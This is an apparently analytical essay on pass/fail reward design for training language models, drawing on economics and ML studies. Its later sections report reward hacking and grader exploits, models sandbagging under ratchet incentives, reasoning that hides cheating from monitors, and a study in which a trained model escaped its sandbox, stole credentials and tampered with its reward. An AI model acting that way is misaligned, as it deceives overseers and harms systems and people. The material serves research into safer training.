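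Managers can also move the cutoff. *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior* (Benson, 2013) uses records from 244 firms to study sales managers who have quotas of their own. A manager who is close to meeting their own quota has a personal reason to keep poor performers on and lower their quotas, even when doing so is worse for the firm. Benson estimates that this motive explains 13% to 15% of cases where managers adjusted a poor performer's quota or kept that person on.

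A cutoff can still motivate people when it is within reach. Kuhn and Yu (2021), in *Kinks as Goals*, studied small shop teams that earned a lump sum for reaching a daily target, along with higher commission rates above certain sales levels. Average sales were higher on days when a bonus or a higher rate was attainable, and daily sales bunched both at the bonus target and at the points where the commission rate rose. The bunching where the rate rose is odd, because each sale beyond such a point pays more, so a team that cared only about money would push past it or stop well short. The teams seem to have treated these points as goals.

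### What carries over to trained models

As in schools, pass/fail grading concentrates learning on borderline cases, although no one in a training run decides to neglect the others. The model learns most from prompts that it passes about half the time. Trainers can correct this more easily than schools can, by giving hard prompts more weight, as MaxRL does.

A model that never passes gets no update from a pure pass/fail reward, so it doesn't change. The contact lens sales agents, by contrast, held back deliberately to save their effort for a better quarter.

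A cutoff that is too high can do more harm when the reward has a second part, such as a tiny penalty for long answers. If every answer in a group fails, the penalty is the only difference between their rewards, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes that difference count as much as one between passing and failing. The model would then learn to give shorter wrong answers. *OPERA* reports a related problem with its reward for correct formatting. The agent scored 50.3 when overlap was the whole reward but 25.0 when overlap made up only 40% of it, because the agent could earn the formatting reward while putting its boxes in the wrong place.

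Models mostly can't shift work between periods as salespeople do, because a grader usually marks each answer separately and extra quality on one prompt doesn't count toward another. An agent working on a long task with a fixed target at regular intervals could shift work this way, and its designer should expect the same bunching that salespeople produce.

The bunching Kuhn and Yu found at the higher commission rates is the least likely to carry over to model training. A sales team can adopt a number as a goal even when stopping there earns nothing extra. GRPO updates depend on the rewards in each group, so a model would not settle at a level where the reward only starts to rise faster. If anything, training would push the model harder toward higher rewards once some of its answers got past that level.

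## Designing a reward without knowing what the agent can do

Suppose a designer has to set one reward for an agent that is equally likely to be weak or strong. The weak agent's best expected score is 30 and the strong agent's is 70. As before, scores have a spread of 10, and the agent overlooks any difference in expected reward of 0.05 or less.

With a cutoff at 50, the weak agent passes only 2.3% of the time at its best. It can't distinguish this from never passing, so it has no reason to try. A cutoff at 30 gives the weak agent a reason to try, but the strong agent can let its expected score fall to about 46 before it detects any loss of reward. The table gives the undetected shortfall for this pair and for a closer pair with capabilities of 40 and 60. The last reward in the table gives 0.5 for reaching the weaker agent's capability and another 0.5 for reaching the stronger agent's.

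| Reward | Capability 30 | Capability 70 | Capability 40 | Capability 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 50 | No limit | 5.4 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Cutoff at the weaker agent's capability | 1.3 | 23.6 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Cutoff at the stronger agent's capability | No limit | 1.3 | No limit | 1.3 |
| Linear, y/100 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Two half-size steps | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

For the distant pair, the two half-size steps are the best compromise. Each agent loses half as much reward per point as it would with a full-size step at its capability, so its shortfall doubles from about 1.3 to 2.5.

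For the closer pair, a single cutoff at 50 is one spread away from each agent. It beats the linear reward and does about as well as the two steps. In general, a cutoff midway between two agents' capabilities beats the linear reward for both agents if they are less than about 28 points apart. If they are more than about 33 points apart, the weaker agent gets no usable signal.

The two steps work because the designer knows that only two capabilities are possible. If the agent's capability could be anywhere on the scale, no reward could do much better than the linear one for every possible agent. To keep every shortfall below d, the expected reward has to rise by at least ε over every stretch of d points. There are 100/d such stretches, and the reward can rise by at most 1 in total, so

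(100/d) · ε ≤ 1, which means d ≥ 100ε = 5.

(This ignores a small correction when d doesn't divide 100 evenly.) A reward that is steeper than the line in one place has to be flatter somewhere else. To do better, the designer needs some information about the agent, and the main proposals differ in where it comes from.

### Placing several cutoffs where outcomes are common

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, compares the problem to measuring an unknown voltage. The needle doesn't move if the meter's range is too high and jumps to the top if it is too low, so the user has to match the range to the likely voltages.

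In Robson's model, a person chooses between two options whose values come from the same distribution F. The person can sense only whether each value is above or below a cutoff c. If the values are on opposite sides, the person picks the higher one. If they are on the same side, the person guesses and is wrong half the time. The chance of a mistake is therefore

½F(c)² + ½(1 − F(c))²,

where F(c) is the share of values below c. This is smallest when F(c) is one half, so the best cutoff is the median, with a 25% chance of a mistake. With N cutoffs, the best arrangement puts an equal share of outcomes in each of the N + 1 intervals, and the chance of a mistake falls to 1/(2(N + 1)). Nine cutoffs reduce it to 5%.

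This counts every mistake equally, although confusing 20 with 40 is worse than confusing 20 with 21. Robson notes that if the size of the loss matters, a single cutoff should be at the mean instead of the median. Netzer (2009), in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, finds that the reward should rise most steeply where choices are frequent and mistakes are serious. If there are many cutoffs, their density should be proportional to the density of outcomes raised to the power 2/3. Where outcomes are eight times rarer, cutoffs should therefore be four times sparser, instead of eight times sparser as they would be if the designer only counted mistakes.

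Applied to the pooled scores of the weak and strong agents, Robson's rule places two cutoffs at about 34 and 66. If each cutoff is worth half the reward, the undetected shortfalls are 3.0 and 2.6 points, close to the 2.5 that a designer would get by knowing the capabilities exactly. But with only one cutoff, the rule places it at the median, 50, and the weak agent gets no usable signal.

The single cutoff fails because Robson's person has a different task from the agent's. A cutoff at 50 is ideal for distinguishing a value of 30 from a value of 70 when both are on offer, but an agent that can reach 30 gets the same reward when it slips to 25. A designer who borrows the rule therefore needs enough cutoffs to put one near each likely capability.

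Adding cutoffs also has a drawback. The reward still rises by only 1 in total, so each step gets smaller as cutoffs are added. With 20 steps spread evenly over the scale, the reward is almost a straight line and the shortfall is back to about 5 points.

#### How cutoffs can find their places

Robson's rule requires the distribution of outcomes, which a designer may not know. Robson, Whitehead and Robalino (2022), in *Adaptive Cardinal Utility*, show that a simple procedure can move the cutoffs to the right places without it. Whenever an outcome lands between two neighbouring cutoffs, each moves one small step towards the other. Intervals that contain many outcomes shrink and the others grow, until all are equally likely to contain the next one. The only information required is which interval each outcome fell in.

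With a single cutoff, the procedure raises it after every pass and lowers it after every fail, so the cutoff settles where the agent passes half the time. The procedure approximates Netzer's arrangement of several cutoffs by moving them more readily when the gap between them is wide.

Larger steps adapt faster but make the cutoffs fluctuate more. Small steps can leave a cutoff behind an agent that is improving. If the agent improves by g points per attempt and the cutoff moves s points each time, the cutoff keeps pace only when its average movement, s(2p − 1), equals g. The pass rate is then

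p = ½ + g/(2s).

An agent that gains 0.1 points per attempt passes 60% of the time if the cutoff moves in steps of 0.5. If the agent improves by more than the step size per attempt, the cutoff never catches up.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, simulate the procedure with nine cutoffs over 100,000 outcomes, permanently improving the distribution after the first 20,000. The average reward jumps, then returns to its old level as the cutoffs move up. Robson and Robalino use this to explain why people's happiness often returns to normal after their circumstances improve. The average reward is therefore also a poor measure of training progress while the cutoffs are moving.

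These models assume that the agent doesn't influence the stream of outcomes. If the agent can lower its scores by putting in less effort, the cutoffs will fall too, because they are based on its actual performance rather than its ability.

### Judging an agent by its past and its peers

Rayo and Becker extend their single-cutoff theorem to an agent whose capability changes over time. The cutoff still belongs at the agent's best expected score, so the designer has to predict that score from the available information.

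In the simplest example, output is effort plus ability, and ability drifts randomly from one period to the next. If the agent always does its best, its last output is the best predictor of the next one, so the cutoff should equal the last output. If only part of a change in ability lasts, the best cutoff depends on several past outputs, with weights that reflect how long the changes last.

Other agents' results help when something affects everyone. In a bad year for fruit, a low harvest is weak evidence of poor effort. If all the agents have the same ability and face the same shock, the best cutoff is their average output. When ability also drifts separately for each agent, the best cutoff is

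own last output + peers' average now − peers' average last time.

For example, if an agent scored 64 last time and its peers' average has since risen from 50 to 55, its cutoff is now 69. The agent passes if it has improved at least as much as its peers have.

The peers' earlier average is essential when agents differ in ability. If half the agents are weak and half are strong, the current average is 50, which is the worst cutoff for the weak agents. The combined rule corrects for this because each agent's own last score reflects its ability.

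If the agent's ability is fixed and the noise in each score is independent, a single past score in the running example is typically off from that ability by 10 points. An average of 25 scores is typically off by only 2. That is precise enough to set the cutoff, because a cutoff one spread too high or too low does little harm.

#### How this compares with GRPO's group average

GRPO's group average, like Rayo and Becker's peer average, removes the effect of whatever the compared results share, such as the question's difficulty. But GRPO subtracts its average after the grader has applied the cutoff, whereas Rayo and Becker use theirs to set the cutoff.

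Suppose a weak model's four answers to a question score 24, 28, 33 and 35. With a fixed cutoff of 50, every reward is 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, but that is also 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. If the trainer instead sets the cutoff at the group's average score, 30, two answers pass with an advantage of +1 and two fail with an advantage of −1.

A trainer who has the scores can also use them as rewards. The weak and the strong model then get equally large updates, so the trainer doesn't need to know how capable the model is.

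#### Simulations with an aspiration level

*The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) tested whether comparisons help an agent learn. Its simulated agents used Q-learning to search a grid for food, and finding food earned an objective reward of 1. The agents learned from a mixture of three quantities: the objective reward, that reward minus what the agent expected, and that reward minus a fixed aspiration level.

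The table shows the average objective reward that the best agent of each kind collected over its lifetime. In the stationary world, the food stayed in place, so an agent that found it could remain there. In the changing world, the food moved every 1,250 steps.

| What the agent learned from | Stationary world | Changing world |
|---|---|---|
| Objective reward | 1,322 | 840 |
| Reward minus expectation | 1,447 | 1,483 |
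| Reward minus aspiration | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Expectation and aspiration together | 2,067 | 2,846 |

The aspiration level works by encouraging exploration. With an aspiration of 0.95, an agent gets −0.95 in every empty place it visits, while places it has never visited still have an estimated value of zero. It therefore prefers new places until it finds the food. An agent that learns from the objective reward gets zero in every empty place, so it wanders at random.

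Performance fell when the aspiration level was too high or too low for the environment. In a larger world with sparser rewards, some agents began to avoid the food, because reaching it sent them back to places they had learned to value very negatively. In a simplified version of that world, lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's life raised the agent's average from 132 to 145.

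These results are good evidence that a relative reward can beat the designer's own objective, but they provide little evidence about the effect of moving a pass/fail grader's cutoff. Dubey and colleagues subtracted a constant, which GRPO would cancel, and kept the reward graded. They also found the best aspiration levels by searching over many values in each environment, which a designer who doesn't know the agent's prospects may not be able to do.

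### The ratchet effect

An agent may hold back if it understands that doing well now will raise the next cutoff. Economists call this the ratchet effect, which Martin Weitzman analysed in 1980.

Rayo and Becker's drifting-ability example shows how much incentive can disappear. Suppose the cutoff is the agent's last score. With a spread of 10, one extra point of expected score raises the current pass rate by 0.04. It also raises the next cutoff by one point, which lowers the next pass rate by 0.04. If the agent values a reward in the next period at β times a reward now, its net gain is

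0.04 · (1 − β).

At β = 0.95 this is 0.002, or 5% of the original incentive. If the effort of gaining a point outweighs that, the agent will work less hard. Someone who looked only at the pass rate would miss this, because an agent that works at any steady level beats its last score about half the time.

Rayo and Becker give a general condition for an agent that has no effort cost. Let αₛ be the amount by which an extra point now raises the cutoff s periods later. The agent gains by holding back if

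Σ βˢαₛ > 1.

A cutoff equal to the last score never meets this condition if β is below 1. A rule that raises the next cutoff by 1.1 points for every extra point scored does meet it at β = 0.95, because 0.95 × 1.1 is 1.045, which is above 1. Under that rule, an agent would do better by deliberately scoring lower.

A slower ratchet weakens the incentive less. If the cutoff is the average of the last ten scores, the sum at β = 0.95 is 0.76, so 24% of the incentive remains. But that cutoff also takes longer to adjust when ability changes.

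A cutoff based only on the average score of an agent's peers avoids the problem in a large group, where one agent's score hardly affects the average. But the agents could agree to ease off, and a peer average suits only agents of similar ability.

The designer could also base the next cutoff on what the agent would have scored with full effort, so that holding back doesn't lower the target. Rayo and Becker suggest that people may do something like this when they judge their success against their own expectations, since they know how hard they tried. An employer or trainer who sees only the score can't make that correction. Rayo and Becker also raise the possibility that people don't foresee how their standards will adapt, and so have no reason to hold back.

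### Letting the agent choose its target

An agent may know its own capability when the designer does not. The designer can then offer a menu of targets and let the agent reveal what it can do by choosing one.

For the agents with capabilities of 30 and 70, the menu could have an easy target that pays 0.44 for a score of at least 30 and a hard one that pays 1 for at least 70. Working at their best, they would expect to earn:

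| Agent | Easy target | Hard target |
|---|---|---|
| Capability 30 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Capability 70 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Each agent does best by choosing the target that matches its capability. The undetected shortfall is 2.9 points for the weak agent and 1.3 for the strong one, compared with 2.5 for both under the two half-size steps. The strong agent's shortfall shrinks because it now faces a full-size step.

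The reward for the easy target has to be less than 0.45. Otherwise the strong agent would have no reason to prefer the harder target, and it might choose the easy one and make less effort. When offering a menu of targets, the designer usually has to weaken the incentive for weak agents so that strong agents won't choose the target meant for weak ones.

In *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts*, Alon, Dütting and colleagues (2023) study menus in a model where agents differ in how much each unit of effort costs them. The agent reports its cost and receives a recommended action and a payment scheme. The designer must choose the schemes so that every agent does best by reporting truthfully and following the recommendation.

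Alon and colleagues show that the best menu may need a number of options proportional to the number of agent types. A menu with a separate scheme for every level of ability is harder to explain to a worker than one with two targets. The designer's profit can even fall when agents' costs become lower overall.

Menus also depend on the agent knowing what it can do. If the strong agent wrongly believes it can only reach 60, it expects to pass the hard target 16% of the time and chooses the easy one. It then has little reason to find out that it could do better.

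### Paying in a straight line

A linear reward needs no estimate of the agent's capability. Its best-known defence is a theorem Gabriel Carroll published in 2015. In his model, an employer knows some of the actions a worker can take but suspects there are others. According to Alon and colleagues, Carroll shows that a linear contract gives the employer the highest worst-case profit.

A straight-line reward guarantees the employer a minimum average payoff. Suppose the employer knows of one action the worker can take, which produces 70 on average and costs the worker 10 in effort. If the employer pays half of the output, this action leaves the worker with 35 − 10 = 25 on average. The worker will switch to an action the employer doesn't know about only if it leaves the worker with at least 25 after effort. The worker's pay for that action must then average at least 25. Since this is half of the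 output, the action produces at least 50 on average, and the employer keeps at least 25.

A bonus gives a much weaker guarantee than the linear contract because it ties the worker's pay to the chance of reaching a threshold rather than to average output. Suppose the employer pays 50 for output of at least 70, and the known action reaches that level half the time. After the action's cost, the worker expects 25 − 10 = 15. Suppose the worker also has a costless trick that produces exactly 70 on 31% of attempts and nothing on the rest. The worker prefers the trick because it earns 15.5 on average. Average output falls to 21.7, and the employer keeps only 6.2.

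The designer in the two-agent example knows what actions do but not how high the agent can score, whereas Carroll's theorem covers a different kind of ignorance. The theorem also assumes that the employer pays the reward out of its own profit, while a training reward takes nothing from the trainer. The argument about stretches of the scale is a closer fit for bounded rewards and an agent that overlooks small differences. Like Carroll's theorem, it favours a straight-line reward if the agent could have any level of capability.

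The main objection to both arguments is that they require the reward to work for every possible capability, when a designer usually knows something about what the agent can do. A designer who knows that the agent's capability is either 40 or 60, for example, can set a cutoff at 50 and more than halve the shortfall that a linear reward would leave.

Alon and colleagues study how well linear contracts do on average when the employer knows the likely range of workers' costs. They prove that a linear contract earns at least a fixed share of the best possible profit if there is enough uncertainty about those costs. If the employer knows the worker's cost exactly, the best contract can out-earn any linear one by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of available actions.

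A wide range of possible workers does not always create enough uncertainty. In one of the paper's examples, the cost per unit of effort is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100, but only workers with costs very close to 1 are worth employing for anything that takes effort, so the employer effectively knows the cost of every worker who matters. Similarly, a trainer who says a model's score "could be anything" may still know roughly what a useful model would score.

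The guarantee also depends on how workers differ. In Alon and colleagues' model, workers differ only in their cost of effort. Alon and colleagues report earlier work by Castiglioni and colleagues in which workers also differ in what their actions produce. In that setting, a linear contract could lose a factor that grew with the number of worker types, even with only two actions.

A designer who can observe only passes and fails can still make the average reward rise linearly with the score by drawing a new cutoff at random from 0 to 100 for each attempt. An attempt that scores 70 then passes with probability 0.7. But the random cutoff adds so much noise that, for a learner scoring near 70 with a spread of 10, it takes about 21 times as many attempts to learn as much as from exact scores.

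### What a model in training knows

The results on menus and the ratchet effect assume an agent that knows its own ability and plans with the rules in mind. Carroll's worker also has to know how much effort each action takes and how much it is likely to pay. Rayo and Becker's agent needs to compare the expected rewards of its current options but doesn't need to foresee how its cutoff will move. The rule for moving several cutoffs doesn't require foresight either.

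A language model in ordinary pass/fail training has little reason to underperform on purpose. Each GRPO update depends only on the current group of answers, so raising the cutoff a week later doesn't change it. A schedule like the one in MedLoc-R1 can therefore raise the cutoff as the model improves without rewarding slow progress. A model could still underperform on purpose if it knew the schedule and cared about future targets, but the updates don't train it to do so.

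This protection disappears if the target moves within a single task. Suppose an agent works for ten periods, earns 1 whenever it beats its previous score, and can choose any score up to 70. If it scores 70 immediately, it passes once, but if it climbs from 7 to 70 in steps of 7, it passes all ten times with an average score of only 38.5. Training reinforces behavior that raises the total reward for the whole task, so the agent can learn this pattern by trial and error, without understanding the rule.

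Models can also learn to choose from a menu by trial and error. Damani and colleagues' confidence reward is such a menu, because each stated confidence has its own reward for a right answer and penalty for a wrong one. Their models learned to choose from it reasonably well.

A menu of targets would be riskier, because a model that learns from its rewards chooses according to what it can do now. Suppose the menu gives a reward of 0.44 for a score of 30 and 1 for a score of 70, and the model currently scores 50 on average but could eventually reach 70. Its average reward is 0.43 for choosing the easy target and 0.02 for the hard one, so training favours the easy target. The hard target becomes the better choice only when the model's average score reaches about 68.5, and the model would gain little reward by improving up to that point because it already passes the easy target 98% of the time.

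A trainer can usually measure a model's current level directly, without offering it a menu of options. The trainer can test the model at will, and 16 attempts are enough to estimate its average score to within about 2.5 points if the standard deviation is 10. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes a method in which a teacher observes the learner's current policy and keeps redesigning the reward to suit it.

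The trainer still doesn't know how well the model could eventually do. This matters less than it would for a worker who chooses how hard to try, because the model improves step by step and each update only needs a cutoff near its current score. But moving the cutoff requires a graded score. If the task is yes-or-no, the trainer can only change the difficulty of the problems.

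## Passing without doing the task: grader errors and reward hacking

Under a pass/fail grader, a wrong answer that slips through earns 1, exactly as much as a perfect one. How much this matters depends on how often the model succeeds honestly. Let p be the true pass rate, a the false-pass rate (the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts) and b the false-fail rate (the share of right outputs that it rejects). The share of rewarded outputs that are wrong is then

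(1 − p)a / [ (1 − p)a + p(1 − b) ].

With a false-pass rate of 2% and no false fails, this gives:

| True pass rate | Rewarded outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 0.2% |

A task that is too hard for the model therefore also rewards more cheating. In the running example, grader errors account for 2% of the passes of an agent of capability 70 when the cutoff is 70, and 46% when it is 90. False fails increase this share by removing honest passes. With a true pass rate of 1%, the share rises from 66% to 80% if the grader also rejects half of the right answers.

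### Random errors and errors a model can repeat

These shares don't settle what the model learns. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, separate random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the output. If errors are random, a right answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so only the gap between them matters:

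J = 1 − a − b.

If a grader passes 2% of wrong answers (a = 2%) and fails no right ones (b = 0), the gap J between the pass rates for right and wrong answers is 0.98. Training still favours right answers, even when only 1% of answers are right, because the grader fails 98% of the wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the rule that a model improves if J is above zero and gets worse if J is below zero. The balance of errors also mattered in its code-generation experiments. At J = 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 with a correct grader.

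Some models can tolerate many random grading errors. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which the grader reversed its verdicts on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% under correct verdicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the grader reversed 30%.

Systematic errors are more dangerous because a model can learn to repeat them. Suppose the 2% of wrong outputs that pass all use the same trick. In the softmax example, the trick and the right answer are then two tied passing answers, and the likelier one gains more at each step. Starting from a true pass rate of 1%, with a single failing answer holding the remaining probability, training goes like this:

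| Average reward | Right answers | Wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (start) | 1% | 2% |
| 50% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 5% | 85% |
| 99% | 2% | 97% |

The reward curve looks excellent throughout, while the share of right answers rises a little and then falls. If the model had started with a true pass rate of 50%, right answers would have been far more common than the trick from the start, and the model would have gradually stopped using the trick.

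### When the grader rejects good work

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems in which a fix counts only if it passes every test. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of these problems.

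In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one implementation. For example, one set of tests imported a function by a name that wasn't in the problem description, so many valid fixes failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had left out. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three. OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole set. But at least 16% of the 500 were faulty, since the audit found roughly 82 faulty problems.

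This evidence comes from evaluation, where a false fail makes a model look worse than it is. In training, if a test required a name that the problem didn't mention, most groups would have no passes, and the few passes would come from the model guessing or remembering the name. OpenAI found a hint of this in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning drew on the software's release notes to supply a parameter that the problem had not specified.

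Studies of training suggest that false fails usually do limited damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals with a grader that rejected correct answers written in a common format. The models stopped using that format and then, after a delay, learned almost as well as they did under a correct grader. But naturally occurring false fails can do lasting harm. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that found 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and repairing such errors raised the trained model's score from 51.8 to 54.5.

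Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tried to correct for false fails without fixing the grader. The obvious method replaces each reward R with (R − a)/(1 − a − b), which is right on average. But this only shifts and rescales the rewards, so GRPO's normalisation would cancel it. Their preferred method skips the normalisation and gives each passing answer a weight of b and each failing one b − 1. A right answer then gets

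(1 − b) · b + b · (b − 1) = 0

on average, and a wrong one gets −(1 − a − b). Training pushes wrong answers down and, on average, leaves right ones alone, whatever the false-pass rate. To estimate b, they sent a sample of the rejected answers to a small language model for a second opinion. Average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were:

| Grader used in training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
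|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.2 | 12.6 |
| Fixed rules | 41.1 | 15.9 |
| Language-model judge | 29.6 | 8.7 |
| Rules, with second opinions on rejections | 39.3 | 14.1 |
| Second opinions and corrected weights | 43.1 | 17.3 |

The correction helped, although Egashira and colleagues consider the method effectively a change of learning rate. More strikingly, training with the judge left Llama worse than before. Rule-based math graders mostly err by failing correct answers, while language-model judges tend to pass wrong ones. The second opinions may have lowered scores for the same reason, since a model that recovers wrongly failed answers also passes some wrong ones.

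### When the grader accepts bad work

Egashira and colleagues used an arithmetic task with exact answers, so they could deliberately make the grader pass some wrong answers and still measure true accuracy. With a correct grader, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the grader also accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

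A model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then reasoned much as before. Once nearly every output passed, rewards within each group hardly differed, so learning stopped. A model rewarded for "python" began writing what looked like computer code and making up its output, instead of using the approach that had solved the problem.

The damage depended on the product of how often the model initially produced the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger earned. A trigger that worked only half the time was not worth learning. But training could collapse even when the initial false-pass rate was very low, so a low error rate in an audit before training is only weak evidence that training will go well.

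Another planted error accepted answers close to the right number, which is like setting the cutoff too low. Within about 50 steps the grader was passing almost every wrong answer, and accuracy levelled off. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right number could make training collapse, even though this let in fewer wrong answers than accepting them on both sides. A likely reason is that a one-sided margin makes it safer to aim to that side of the right number, while the right number is still the safest target when the margin is symmetric.

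Models also exploit such weaknesses when nobody has planted them. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment with a pass/fail language-model judge in which 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. In code, an adversarial search found wrong fixes that passed the tests for 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, so the benchmark accepts some wrong fixes as well as rejecting some correct ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered training study, found that weak tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. Three unrelated models already produced the characteristic wrong programs before training, and the weak tests rewarded them. Unlike an empty answer, which works on every question, a wrong program that passes one problem's tests rarely helps with the next problem.

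A grader's false-pass rate can also change as the model changes. In one study in the survey, the share of wrong answers that a judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. Trainers therefore need to keep checking the grader during the run. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) counts the outputs that a grader accepts but a stricter one rejects. In the leaky-test study, outputs from training exposed 74 weak tasks that an earlier audit had cleared.

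### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in the company's coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). They trained the models on programming problems with three known loopholes in the grading. The main reward was pass/fail, with a smaller reward for formatting.

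In one version, the researchers described the loopholes in the prompt and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat anyway under most training settings. In the other, the researchers first trained each model on about 70,000 invented articles and papers that described the loopholes, and didn't mention them in the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Among other changes, the researchers had moved to harder problems, which a strong model solved only about 5% of the time. They say the harder problems made cheating more consistent, which is what the false-pass arithmetic predicts.

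The effect on other behaviour was uneven. In the four runs that learned to cheat from the invented documents, the researchers' overall misbehaviour score ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of this came from one test, Frame Colleague, where the rate reached 65% in the worst run. Compared with identical training in which the loopholes were closed, the increase was clear for the larger Olmo model but less clear for the smaller one, because its comparison model had also drifted. The invented documents had already raised misbehaviour in two models before any reinforcement learning.

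With a KL penalty of 0.02 instead of zero, a model still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. A developer who monitors the reasoning for signs of cheating could therefore miss more of it. Golechha and colleagues are cautious about this result because it comes from only a couple of comparisons.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, found much more severe effects at Anthropic. They trained a model the size of the company's Opus models on 80 production environments that they knew could be cheated. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Without this training, the same model never carried out an unauthorised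 cyberattack.

The trained model appeared aligned when no grader was in view and misbehaviour would bring no reward, and the researchers found no sign of self-preservation or of planning for reward beyond the current task. This makes the problem hard to catch with ordinary tests. Anthropic has separately described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Qi and colleagues tentatively call cheating in training a plausible risk factor for recent incidents of this kind, but they have not shown that it caused them.

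Golechha and colleagues had suggested that their results might be weaker because a model can memorise three loopholes, while a large variety may teach it to look for reward wherever it can. The Anthropic result with 80 environments fits this idea, though the models also differed in size and earlier training. Both experiments show what rewarded cheating can do, but neither compared pass/fail with graded rewards, so they don't show whether the cutoff made the effects worse.

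### Whether a cap makes a reward safer

According to Cai, Wang and colleagues, many developers convert rewards to 0 or 1 to make graders harder to exploit, since an extreme outcome then earns nothing extra. Suppose a bug in a scoring program gives 1,000 points once in every hundred attempts to exploit it, while honest work earns 1 point 90% of the time. Without a cap, the exploit averages 10 points and honest work 0.9. With a cap of 1 point per attempt, the exploit averages 0.01, so training favors honest work.

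GRPO's normalisation does not remove this danger. Suppose a group of 16 answers contains one exploit that scores 1,000, four honest passes that score 1 and eleven failures that score 0. The exploit gets an advantage of +3.87, while the honest passes get −0.255, almost the same as the failures' −0.259, so training would make honest passes less likely. With a pass/fail reward, the exploit and the honest passes all get +1.48 and the failures get −0.67, so training would still reinforce the exploit, but it would reinforce the honest passes too.

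This protection comes from capping the reward, so a graded reward with a maximum of 1 provides it too. The argument also assumes that the exploit is attractive because of the size of its reward rather than its reliability, that honest work often passes, and that the agent can't change how its reward is computed or capped.

The main reply is that an agent with a capped reward still benefits from raising its chance of getting the maximum. If honest work passes 90% of the time and tampering with the grader passes 99% of the time, the agent does better by tampering. Even with a 99.9% chance of passing, it gains a little by acquiring more computing power than it needs or by stopping anyone who might interrupt it. Only a penalty for such steps, inside the reward or outside it, would remove the incentive to take them.

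A cap does at least limit how strong a deterrent has to be. Suppose an overseer catches tampering with probability q and withholds the reward, and tampering otherwise always succeeds. An agent with an honest pass rate of p then prefers honest work when

p > 1 − q.

At p = 0.99, catching just over 1% of attempts is enough, but at p = 0.02 the overseer has to catch more than 98%. The safeguard therefore works on easy tasks but is close to worthless on hard ones, where an agent below its cutoff already has reason to gamble. If the reward has no upper limit, a large enough reward outweighs any detection rate below 100%.

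Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), give a formal reason not to treat a cutoff as a harmless simplification. They call a proxy reward hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. When outcomes are certain, a cutoff can give a 71 and a 95 the same reward, but it never ranks the 71 higher. When outcomes are uncertain, a cutoff can reverse the order, for example by ranking a safe strategy that reliably passes above a riskier one with a higher average score. The paper makes the same point with a step function used as a proxy for a bell-shaped reward.

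Rewards without a cutoff can also be hacked. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) proves that, when an agent can use any randomised policy, every proxy is hackable unless it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The definition is strict, since a proxy counts as hackable if any change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, even if training would never find that change.

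### Satisficing and quantilizers

Maximising a capped reward differs from satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough. An agent that maximises a threshold reward keeps trying to raise its chance of passing, however high that chance already is. A satisficer might accept any strategy with at least a 90% chance of passing, so it would have no reason to look for drastic steps that raise its chance from 95% to 99.9%. But it would still take over the grader if that were the first strategy it found that met the 90% threshold.

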